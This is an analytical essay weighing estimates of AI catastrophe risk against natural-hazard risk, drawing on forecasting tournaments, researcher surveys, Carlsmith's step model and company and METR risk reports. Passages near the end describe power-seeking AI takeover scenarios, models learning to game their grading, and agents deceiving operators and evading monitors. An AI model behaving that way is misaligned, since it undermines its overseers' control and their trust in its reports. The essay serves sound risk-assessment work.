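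The philosopher Teruji Thomas has since questioned whether any correction is needed, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). Observers are more likely to exist if catastrophes are rare. A Bayesian who counts her existence as evidence that they are rare, instead of taking it for granted, gets the original e^(−μ*t*) back. Either way, selection does not seem to be the main weakness of the bound.

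### Baum's objection

The larger problem is that the world has changed. In *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, Baum (2022) argues that the survival of scattered hunter-gatherers is weak evidence of how modern civilisation would cope with the same hazards. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, and global civilisation is much younger.

Solar storms are Baum's clearest example. Estimates of how often a storm as strong as the one in 1859 occurs range from once every 100 years to once every 500. Such a storm would have done almost no harm for most of human history, but now it could damage power grids, satellites and pipelines. A small asteroid's explosion could also lead to far more damage than the blast itself would cause if a government mistook it for a nuclear attack. Baum counts seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which an asteroid or meteor prompted some military reaction.

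A deadly disease that might once have killed only an isolated group, leaving no trace for archaeologists, could now spread everywhere through modern travel. But medicine, food stores and a much larger, more widely spread population have probably reduced some risks.

Much of this concerns collapse rather than extinction. A power failure could kill enormous numbers of people in cities without killing everyone who can farm or fish. Baum agrees that collapse is generally more likely than extinction, and that the long record makes frequent, unsurvivable natural hazards improbable. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues limit their bound to risks that have stayed constant or fallen. They add that if a natural disease now had more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing extinction, modern conditions must have multiplied the danger at least 14 times on their loosest bound, and 870 times on their tightest.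 Human activity would then account for most of that risk.

The reply supports the bound on extinction but not every estimate of existential catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that natural hazards would cause a modern civilisation to collapse once every 2,000 years, and that 1% of collapses are permanent. The risk of permanent collapse would then be 1 in 2,000 per century, five times Ord's total for natural hazards. Humanity's 200,000 years of survival don't rule out this rate, because civilisation did not exist for nearly all of that time.

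### What a short record says about a new technology

Baum also sets out a formula for estimating the chance of a failure that has never happened. After *n* years without one, the annual probability is

P = 1/(3*n*)

The annual rate can also be estimated as 1 divided by three times the number of years without the event. For 200,000 years, this gives about 1 in 600,000. Unlike the survival bound, this is a single estimate. It uses a rate at which going that long without the event would have had about a 72% chance. For nuclear weapons, which were 77 years old when Baum wrote, it gives 1/231, or about 0.4% a year.

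For an AI technology that is four years old, the formula gives an annual rate of 1/12, or 8%, which implies a 58% chance of catastrophe within a decade. The formula uses only the length of the record, so it gives the same rate for any four-year-old technology, even a household appliance, and a high rate for anything new.

The four quiet years are slight evidence of safety. A harmless technology would certainly get through them, while one with an 8% annual risk would have a 71% chance of doing so, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 in favour of the harmless one. A survival bound based on the same record is hardly more useful, because a technology with a 44% annual risk would still have a 1 in 10 chance of lasting four years.

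The estimate also depends on the start date. Counting from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, where AI research got its name, gives 70 years without a catastrophe and an annual risk of about 0.5%. Neither start date helps if the danger comes from systems nobody has built yet. Baum's objection to using early human history applies even more strongly here, since AI systems change much faster than civilisation does.

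### Where the difference from AI is one of degree

Ord also reached his AI estimate by multiplying two numbers. One of them, the 20% chance that humanity loses control to a superior intelligence, is a judgement about how people would cope, like the 1 in 67 for supereruptions. The two judgements differ only in degree. The volcanic one has more evidence behind it, including Toba, but the people who lived through Toba had no cities or world trade.

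The other factors differ much more. Geologists have to correct for missing eruptions and choose a prior, but they can count past eruptions, and new evidence from rocks or ice cores can show that they were wrong. Nobody can calculate Ord's estimate of a 50% chance of a transition to superhuman AI this century from past transitions, because there haven't been any.

A hazard's measured frequency also sets an upper limit on its existential risk, even if the guess about survival is wrong. If every supereruption ended in existential catastrophe, the risk from them would be about 1 in 150 per century, one-fifteenth of Ord's figure for AI. If every impact by an asteroid over 1 kilometre ended that way, the risk from those would be between about 1 in 130,000 and 1 in 54,000. These limits don't cover smaller events that set off a nuclear war or bring down power grids. For AI, both factors are judgements,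 so someone who rejects Ord's 50% and 20% could put the risk almost anywhere between 0 and 1 without contradicting any measured rate.

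## What surveys and forecasts of AI catastrophe measure

Ord's AI estimate rests on his own judgement, but researchers have asked thousands of other people similar questions. The answers are informative only if they reflect what people know about AI, and not just who answered or how the researchers worded the questions.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Williams, who wrote up part of the tournament with the institute. Superforecasters are people with an excellent forecasting record, mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a hundredfold disagreement comes from this tournament.

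Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results, describes a more thorough procedure than a survey. Over four stages, participants discussed their forecasts in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their numbers, and the organisers gave prizes for good reasons. For questions beyond 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, so participants also had to predict each other's answers. "Extinction" meant a world population below 5,000. The median forecasts were:

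| AI causes extinction by | Superforecasters (88) | AI experts (29) | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The AI experts also disagreed with each other. The middle half of their answers for 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, a nearly fiftyfold range that is much wider than the eightfold gap between the two medians.

Some of that gap came from different views about how soon very capable AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, participants had to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour or would change the economy just as much. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still about six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. Most of their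 disagreement was therefore about what would happen once such systems existed. That is also the harder of Ord's two factors to find evidence for.

People who scored well on predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk. The median for 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, although the latter group had only five members. Predicting other participants well is weak evidence of being able to judge the chance of extinction. Hadshar points out that the superforecasters did better overall because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have often discussed forecasts together. They were no better than the experts at predicting the experts.

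The two groups agreed more about how to allocate resources. Both gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risk and of 100 new researchers' time. The superforecasters put nuclear war first only in their final answer to a question about dividing $50 billion in a hypothetical world with no existing spending.

### The same people on natural hazards

The tournament's forecasters also estimated the risk of extinction from non-human causes other than disease. Because the same people answered this question and the AI question under the same rules, their answers come closest to measuring both kinds of risk by one method. The superforecasters' median for non-human causes was 0.0043% by 2100, or about 1 in 23,000. Their AI figure is 88 times as high, whereas Ord's is 1,000 times his total for natural risks.

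Ord and the superforecasters both put the risk from nuclear war at roughly ten times the natural risk (Ord at 10 times, the superforecasters at 17), but they disagree about AI. Ord puts AI risk at 100 times the nuclear risk, while the superforecasters put it at five times. Hadshar's claim that they agree on the ratios between AI, nuclear and natural risk is therefore only half right.

The spread of opinion is more surprising. The next table shows it for superforecasters and experts of every kind, excluding the few who answered exactly zero (seven for AI and nine for non-human causes).

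| Extinction by 2100 from | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Highest ÷ lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 1 in 1.1 million | 1% | 37% | 390,000 |
| Non-human causes | 1 in 6.6 million | 0.005% | 1% | 66,000 |

Forecasters' estimates of natural hazard risk differed by a factor of 66,000, even though they could have looked up evidence from craters, ice cores and 200,000 years of human survival. The spread of their AI estimates was only about six times as wide. A wide spread therefore doesn't by itself show that evidence is missing. Some of it probably reflects how badly people handle very small probabilities, whatever the subject.

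Humanity's survival record can be used to correct extreme forecasts of natural extinction. A 1% chance of natural extinction by 2100 is about 1 in 7,800 per year. At that rate, humans would have had roughly a 6 in a trillion chance of surviving for 200,000 years. Unless modern conditions have made natural hazards far deadlier, the one in twenty forecasters who said 1% or more were wrong. Nobody has a comparable argument against the forecasters who put the risk from AI at 37%, or against those who put it at one in a million.

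### What the resolved questions show

The organisers hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the 38 of 172 questions that have resolved so far. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three standard tests of AI models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

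| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each of the four results favours the experts' forecasts by a factor of between 2 and 4. The combined factor is probably much closer to that of a single result than to the product of all four, which is about 65. Multiplying them would be right only if the results were independent, and all four reflect the same general improvement in language models.

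The experts' advantage didn't extend to other subjects. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue.

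Forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on existential risk, so neither people who worry about the risk nor people who don't can claim that the better forecasters agree with them. This isn't strong evidence that no link exists, because 38 questions give only a rough measure of skill, and many of them concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030.

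The results are indirectly relevant to the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%. The superforecasters were most surprised by how fast AI improved, and they had said that very capable AI by 2070 would raise their estimate more than fourfold. A superforecaster who now assumes such AI will arrive by then should, by the group's own figures, put the risk by 2100 at about 1%, which is still well below the 6% that the experts gave on the same assumption.

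### Percentages and odds

In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, the institute's researchers asked 912 college graduates for probabilities as percentages. The median answer was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction by AI. In a follow-up, the researchers gave people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president, and then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X" instead of giving a percentage.

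| Median answer for 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after examples | Factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Estimates that fall by a factor of 600,000 when the form changes hardly measure beliefs about AI. But the researchers changed two things at once: they asked for odds instead of percentages, and they added examples. Respondents who had just read about lightning and presidents may have copied the size of those numbers, so the examples may have mattered more than the odds. A survey that gave the same examples as percentages would help to separate the two effects.

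Katja Grace, who runs the best-known survey of AI researchers, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that experts' answers probably don't suffer in the same way. Someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% but feels she ought to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why she would enter 5. Many researchers also answer 10% or 50%, which can't be clumsy attempts to express a tiny number. And if seeing examples of rare events lowered people's estimates so drastically, researchers who had thought a great deal about the subject should give much lower figures than the rest, but they give similar or slightly higher ones.

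These are good replies, particularly the last, but they can't replace running the experiment on experts. An effect a thousandth as large would still matter in deciding whether the risk is 3% or 0.38%.

AI's share of the total extinction risk changed little between formats, from 40% when people answered in percentages to 50% when they answered in odds. The medians for AI and total risk may come from different people, so this is only suggestive, but it would make sense if respondents had a rough idea of how hazards compare and almost no idea of their absolute size. If so, it would be particularly bad to compare an AI figure from a survey in percentages with an asteroid figure from a source that uses odds.

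### The survey of 2,778 AI researchers

For several years the most quoted figure for AI risk was 5%. It comes from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, who surveyed researchers in October 2023. They wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 answered. Each respondent got one of three versions of a question about AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species":

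- One asked for the probability that future AI advances would do this, with no time limit. The median was 5%.
- Another asked about the next 100 years. The median was again 5%.
- The last asked about humans' inability to control advanced AI systems doing this. The median was 10%.

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the probability of those outcomes from loss of control can't be higher than their probability from AI advances overall. Different people answered each version of the question, so no one contradicted themselves, but the results show that naming a particular danger can double the answer.

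A median also doesn't show how far the highest answers lie above it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2% for the first version, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high answers. Someone who treats the respondents as equally reliable and follows Lewis's rule for uncertain chances would act on the mean.

The usual complaint about the survey, which only 15% of those invited answered, is that worried researchers were more likely to respond. Grace replies that the invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress, that respondents were paid, and that 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The median was also 5% among people who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is a convincing defence against the charge that activists produced the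 result, but it is less reassuring about the number itself. If people who have barely considered a question give the same median answer as everyone else, their answers can't owe much to evidence about it.

Grace accepts that the forecasts are unreliable and that it is unclear how many respondents meant literal extinction. She thinks the survey was mainly valuable for disproving a common claim that nobody working in AI was worried. It did that well, and didn't need the 5% figure to do it.

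### What people say in 2026

More recent surveys differ mainly because they ask different people. At the start of a public event at Harvard on AI risk, the median answer to a similar question was between 40% and 60%. Among 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in existential-risk work who answered a survey in February 2026, the median for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. People who consider the danger negligible rarely attend such events or work in the field, so we can infer little from either figure about what an average expert believes.

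The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them for the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. The question specified how quickly AI would improve, so that estimates wouldn't differ merely because people expected different rates of progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

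| Median expert | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the rapid-progress scenario, the median expert on the panel put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The experts typically attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI in that scenario and about 30% in the slow-progress one.

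These figures are for catastrophe, not extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts rated a catastrophe of this size by 2100 four times as likely as extinction, and the superforecasters rated it between five and six times as likely. If similar ratios held in 2026, the 10% would correspond to an extinction risk of roughly 2%.

A lower threshold changes the estimates far more. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a Delphi study of 272 experts, defined a catastrophe as a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. The experts gave each of 18 types of AI risk, out of 24, more than a 10% chance of causing one within five years. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85% (1 − 0.9^18), although it could be little more than 10% if they tended to happen together. The institute's panel considered an event that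 killed at least 50 people or cost $100 billion. Its median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031 if it came at all. Together these imply about a 16% chance by 2031, even though the event requires far fewer deaths. The Delphi study's "intangible" harms may explain some of the difference, but the two groups' forecasts still seem hard to reconcile.

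Opinions also change as AI improves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panellists who had rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in the summer of 2025 rated it again about nine months later. The scale has ten levels, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Superforecasters raised their average from 7.50 to 7.89, and experts raised theirs from 7.86 to 8.06. In 2022 the superforecasters had expected much slower progress than the experts did, but they now gave slightly earlier dates for human-level AI. Both groups were evidently responding to evidence about how capable AI would become. The scale measures impact, whether good or bad, and most superforecasters expected AI to benefit the United States over the next 20 years.

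### Building an estimate from cases or from steps

If surveys only collect opinions, an analyst might instead estimate the probability of AI catastrophe in a way that others can check. One way is to list several reference classes, since no single class is right, then work out a rate for each and average the rates.

Suppose she considers only two. The first is major new technologies, none of which has caused human extinction. Even if she allows for the shortness of the record, she might put that rate at 1 in 1,000. The second is species that met a more intelligent competitor, where she might put the chance of extinction or permanent subjection at 1 in 3. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that the first class is the better guide, her estimate is

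(0.9 × 0.001) + (0.1 × 0.333) = 3.4%

At even odds between the classes, her estimate is 17%, and if she gives the second class only 1%, it is 0.4%. Those three answers cover most of the range between the superforecasters and the most worried experts, and they differ only in how closely she assumes AI resembles a rival species. She can get the two rates from past cases, but not how much weight to give each class.

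The other approach breaks an argument into steps. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this for the danger from AI systems that can plan and that understand their situation well enough to seek power. Hadshar quotes his probabilities for the first four steps by 2070, each of which assumes that the earlier ones have happened:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems: 65%.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them: 80%.
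3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous harm, for example more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.

Multiplying these probabilities gives 13.5%. Carlsmith put the chance of existential catastrophe at about 5%, which implies a little under a 40% chance that harm on that scale would become existential.

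Estimating each step separately lets people see where they disagree, which a single figure such as 5% doesn't. But small errors accumulate, and few people could say confidently that 40% is a better estimate than 50% for the third step. Raising each of the four probabilities by ten percentage points brings the product to 25%, and lowering each by ten brings it to 6%.

An argument with more steps tends to produce a lower estimate, because people rarely feel sure enough to give 99% to a claim about the future. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, and a sceptic can usually find another step to add. When estimating a later step, forecasters may also forget to assume that the earlier ones have happened. If powerful systems have already gone badly wrong once, the next failure is more likely than it looks from today. The product covers only one route to disaster and omits others, such as a tyrant's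 use of obedient AI.

### Does evidence about today's systems narrow the range?

There is now evidence for some of Carlsmith's steps. Companies already sell AI agents that can plan, and have strong reasons to do so. Someone who thinks this settles his first two steps can set both to 100%. Because he had given them a combined probability of 52%, this raises his 5% estimate to nearly 10%, which is the most that evidence on those two steps alone can raise it. The remaining steps are about whether such systems will seek power and whether people will stop them.

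AI companies now publish assessments of catastrophic risk from their own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models contributing substantially to a later catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", though it noted that the evidence might still support the old rating. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains that the report treats misalignment separately from automated AI research and from chemical and biological weapons, and doesn't claim to cover every danger.

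In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk from misalignment was low. Its best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

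This is evidence about a short period. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, assessed a four-week period. Suppose that "low" means a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe this year. Someone who puts the risk for the century at 10% can accept that and still assign 9.9% to the years that follow. If today's models are safe because they are weak, the finding also stops being reassuring once a company builds a stronger one. Pessimists and optimists both expected weak systems to be fairly safe, so the finding gives little reason to favor either view.

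Less than a month after METR's review, Paul Christiano gave a warning that sounded very different. He heads the Alignment Research Center, formerly led AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the opening of his Toronto lectures, where he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that people would be as powerless to stop them as an individual is to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

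OpenAI board member Paul Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026), and near 50% over three years if AI companies don't take proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026). He also thinks that, without a slowdown, there is a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will appear within a year (Patel, 2026). If that is the main route to a takeover, the 10% implies about a 30% chance that such a system would take over (0.1 ÷ 0.33). His estimate then has the same form as Ord's, but allows a year rather than a century for such a system to appear.

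*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists experts' estimates of doom, from 10% at the bottom of Geoffrey Hinton's range to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, and gives 46% for Christiano. The list states neither a period nor an outcome for each person, so comparing his 46% with "near 50%" doesn't show how far his opinion has moved. A 46% chance of disaster at some point would be a much milder claim than a 50% chance of takeover by late 2029.

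Christiano's and METR's views are compatible, because METR judged the models that existed in July 2026 and Christiano was talking about what companies might build next. Both think a great deal depends on capability, and outsiders can measure progress there. Tests can also show how often agents deceive their operators, whether monitors catch them, and whether companies fix the problem. Results like these could justify large changes to Carlsmith's third and fourth probabilities.

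Experiments on AI systems provide much less evidence about whether a serious failure would become permanent. Geologists can study how people fared after the Toba eruption, but nobody has observed a society trying to regain control from an AI system that was working to keep it. Testing a weaker system that engineers are ready to switch off does not reproduce that situation well, and an experiment that did would be too dangerous to run.

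Christiano's forecast at least has an early deadline, November 2029. If the companies take no precautions and no takeover has happened by then, the result would favour a confident sceptic by about two to one, because Christiano gave no takeover about a 50% chance under that condition and the sceptic would have given it nearly 100%. If the companies do take precautions, as he is urging them to, three years without a takeover will provide very little evidence about whether he was right.

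## Natural risk as the standard that AI risk must meet

Price's limit, based on aviation's safety record, was so low that nearly every estimate of AI risk exceeded it. Natural hazards are another obvious source for such a limit, because humanity has always lived with them. Physicists discussed using them to limit the acceptable risk from particle colliders long before anyone applied the idea to AI.

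### The asteroid test

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider began its experiments, physicists at the European laboratory CERN calculated that the chance of it destroying the Earth was below 2 in 100 million over its planned ten years. They called this "a safe and stringent upper bound". The physicist Adrian Kent disagreed. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplied the limit by the world's population of 6 billion and got 120 expected deaths. He thought it clear that no government would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people.

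The leader of the CERN group called the multiplication "absurd". Kent defended it with two ordinary principles of risk analysis: people are generally averse to risk, and killing a million people at once is at least a million times as bad as killing one. Together, these principles imply that a 2 in 100 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths. The other group had originally said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but it dropped the phrase after Kent complained.

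Kent also worked out what limit would be consistent with existing safety rules. British guidelines on nuclear waste required operators to keep reducing the risk of an accident that might kill about five people until it was below 1 in a million per year. Allowing the same number of expected deaths gives a limit of roughly 1 in 10^15 per year for a catastrophe that would kill all 6 billion people. If future generations count equally, and there could be 10^17 future lives before the Earth becomes uninhabitable, the limit falls to 1 in 10^22.

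The *asteroid test* is far more permissive. An asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. Kent lowered the risk by up to a factor of ten to allow for the chance that people would survive, which puts the yearly risk of extinction between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. Under the test, an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is below about 1 in a billion per year. That permits six expected deaths a year in a population of 6 billion, a million times as many as Kent's limit based on the radiation rules. Several people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven, the collider's home laboratory, discussed the test as a way to justify the collider. But the CERN group's limit of 2 in a billion per year would have narrowly failed it.

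Kent had two main objections. The first was that a danger people already face doesn't excuse adding another. Everyone now alive will almost certainly die within 120 years, but that would hardly excuse an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year. The second was that the test treats the asteroid risk as either unavoidable or small enough to tolerate. Astronomers can search for asteroids and engineers can try to deflect them. Governments were already considering both, so society had not obviously accepted the risk.

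These are good reasons not to accept a technology just because it passes the test. A new risk smaller than the asteroid risk may still be unacceptable, especially if it is easy to avoid. But these reasons don't justify accepting a technology that fails the test, since Kent wanted a stricter standard.

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has applied a version of the test to AI. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes his December 2025 testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. Russell said people need to be confident that the risk from AI is no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar hazards, and suggested that humanity might accept a risk of about 1 in 100 million per year. This limit is ten times looser than the one Kent discussed and equals Ord's asteroid estimate spread evenly over a century. Russell said he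 didn't know where other experts got figures such as 25%, but that nothing they had told him suggested a risk anywhere near as low as his limit.

A natural-risk standard of 1 in 100 million per year adds up to a limit of about 1 in 1.3 million from 2022 to 2100. Participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave enormously different estimates of the chance of extinction by AI, but about 95% of those who gave a figure above zero put it above this limit.

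The limit depends on which natural hazards it includes. Kent used asteroids because he thought they were the largest natural extinction risk that anyone could estimate reasonably well. Ord estimates that supervolcanoes are a hundred times as dangerous as asteroids, and he puts the total risk from natural hazards at 1 in a million per year. A limit based on that total would be a thousand times looser than the asteroid limit, but the risk it allows over a century would still be only a thousandth of Ord's 10% estimate for AI.

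A sceptic can fairly object that no company could prove that a new technology meets such a limit. Kent's rule for an upper limit is to ask whether one would go ahead if the true risk were exactly that high. Collider physicists could point to cosmic rays, which have struck the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. There is no equivalent natural evidence for advanced AI, so a company would need an extremely reliable theory of its own system, and Russell says nobody understands how current systems work. AI therefore fails the test partly because people know so little about it. Whether that is a reason to stop depends on what people would lose by stopping, which the test leaves out.

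### What a year's delay costs

Kent accepted that a risk might be worth taking for its benefits. If AI could protect people from natural hazards, natural risk is one of the disadvantages of going without it.

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) uses Bostrom's distinction between a *state risk*, which accumulates for as long as people remain exposed, and a *step risk*, which comes all at once with a particular event. Asteroids are a state risk, and the arrival of superintelligence is a step risk. Delaying superintelligence gives researchers more time to make it safe but leaves people exposed to asteroids and volcanoes for longer.

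McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that safety research would take about 50 years to remove nearly all of this risk. Each year of delay would then cut the risk by 1 percentage point. Ord estimates the existential risk from all natural hazards at 1 in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001 percentage points a year. On these numbers, a year's delay removes 10,000 times as much AI risk as it adds in natural risk.

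The break-even point shows how much of this depends on the guesses. Let *a* be the chance that AI causes a catastrophe if someone launches it now, *d* the amount by which a year's delay would reduce that chance, and *n* the natural risk during the year. Assume that AI ends natural risk if it goes well. The chance that humanity comes through safely is then

1 − *a* if the launch is now

(1 − *n*) × (1 − *a* + *d*) if the launch is a year later

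Suppose AI launched now has a risk *a* of causing catastrophe, a year of natural hazards has a risk *n*, and waiting a year lowers the AI risk by *d*. Waiting is safer if *d* > *n*(1 − *a*)/(1 − *n*). This threshold is at most *n* if the AI risk is at least as high as the natural risk. In that case, with *n* at 1 in a million, waiting is safer if it lowers the AI risk by more than 1 in a million.

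If McAleese greatly overestimates AI risk and Ord greatly underestimates natural risk, the AI risk might be 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 2, and the natural risk might be 1 in 100,000 per year, ten times Ord's figure. Delay would then be worthwhile only if it removed more than a hundredth of the AI risk. McAleese's guess is that it removes 1 percentage point out of 50, or a fiftieth, which is twice the required reduction. With the natural risk at Ord's figure, the AI risk would have to be below 1 in 20,000 for delay not to be worthwhile. The critic who lowered a 10% forecast to 0.5% would still be a hundred times above that.

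The natural risk of extinction is unlikely to be much more than ten times Ord's figure, because 1 in 100,000 per year is close to the loosest survival bound. Because the evidence about nature is this good, an estimate of AI risk can be wrong by a factor of thousands without changing the answer, provided the error is only in its size.

Readers questioned McAleese's other assumptions in comments on the forum version of *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* One doubted that safety research would reduce risk at a constant rate, since going from 50% to 49% is probably much quicker than going from 2% to 1%. McAleese replied that he had expected a growing number of researchers to make up for diminishing returns, and he later added a curve that flattens out. The same reader asked why a safe superintelligence would remove every other risk. McAleese thinks this follows almost by definition,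 because such a system would be both safe and powerful enough to deal with other dangers. If it removed only half of the other risks, less would be lost by waiting, and the case for delay would be stronger.

### Adding nuclear war and engineered pandemics

Natural hazards are a small part of what a safe superintelligence might prevent. Again using Ord's table, McAleese adds nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural pandemics, which brings the state risk to about 0.003% a year. He then considers engineered pandemics and Ord's two categories of other human-made risks, which together come to about 8% over the century, nearly as much as Ord's 10% for AI.

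The next table shows how the break-even changes as more of these hazards are included in the standard. It assumes that each year of delay removes a fiftieth of the remaining AI risk and that every other hazard is spread evenly over the century. The even spread is a crude assumption for engineered pandemics, which depend on future inventions. The last column starts from an AI risk of 10%.

| Risks that safe AI would end | Added by a year's delay | AI risk below which delay stops paying | Years of delay before that point |
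| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural hazards, at Ord's figure | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 380 |
| Natural hazards, ten times higher | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 260 |
| Natural hazards at Ord's figure, nuclear war, environmental damage and natural pandemics | 1 in 31,000 | 1 in 600 | 200 |
| All of those, engineered pandemics and other human-made risks | 1 in 1,100 | 4% | 40 |

Nobody is proposing to wait 380 years. The number shows only how little natural hazards do to limit a delay. Ord's 10%, the 3% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament and the superforecasters' 0.38% are all high enough to favour delay in the first three rows. In the last row, only Ord's is. (Anyone who thinks Ord is too worried about AI may well think he is too worried about engineered pandemics too, and should then lower both.)

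This comparison is less secure than the earlier result because no geological record limits the figure that AI risk is compared with. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, like his AI estimate, is a judgement about something that has never happened. Forecasts of nuclear war also differ widely. If engineered pandemics are three times as dangerous as Ord thinks, or a tenth as dangerous, the threshold for AI changes substantially.

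McAleese considers a *reordering strategy*, which means building AI early so it can protect people from other dangerous inventions. Humanity would then have to survive only the AI transition, instead of several dangerous technologies followed by AI, but there would be less time to make AI safe. He prefers *differential technological development*, in which governments slow down dangerous technologies in general and speed up protective ones, though he admits this would take a great deal of international cooperation. He concludes that delaying AI is wise if the other human-made risks are low or falling, and that speeding it up may be better if they are higher than the AI risk or rising.

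### AI has no baseline rate

An asteroid rate can leave out human action, but AI risk has no such baseline, as a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out. Any estimate of AI risk therefore assumes something about what people will do. McAleese suggests that the chance of catastrophe might be 90% or higher if someone built a superintelligence without any safety research. He gives 50% for one built in 2022, after limited research, and uses Ord's 10% for a century in which people make a serious effort to reduce the risk. All three could appear in a table as "the risk from AI", but they differ because they assume different precautions, so any comparison with the asteroid rate depends on which precautions are assumed.

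Publishing a forecast can also change the risk it estimates. If governments respond to a 10% estimate with precautions that cut the risk to 2%, the estimate may still have been right for the policies in force when the forecaster made it. Publishing an astronomer's estimate of the natural impact rate doesn't change that rate.

The delay calculation avoids part of the objection because it needs only the difference in risk between launching now and launching a year later. But nobody has measured that difference, and it could be negative. McAleese worries that computer chips would keep getting cheaper during a delay, so that more organisations could afford to build a superintelligence, including some with no safety team. A war could also make cooperation harder. When the AI risk is weighed only against natural hazards, its size matters much less than whether delay raises or lowers it. If a year's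 delay raised the AI risk by even 1 in a million, it would be a mistake however small the natural risk was.

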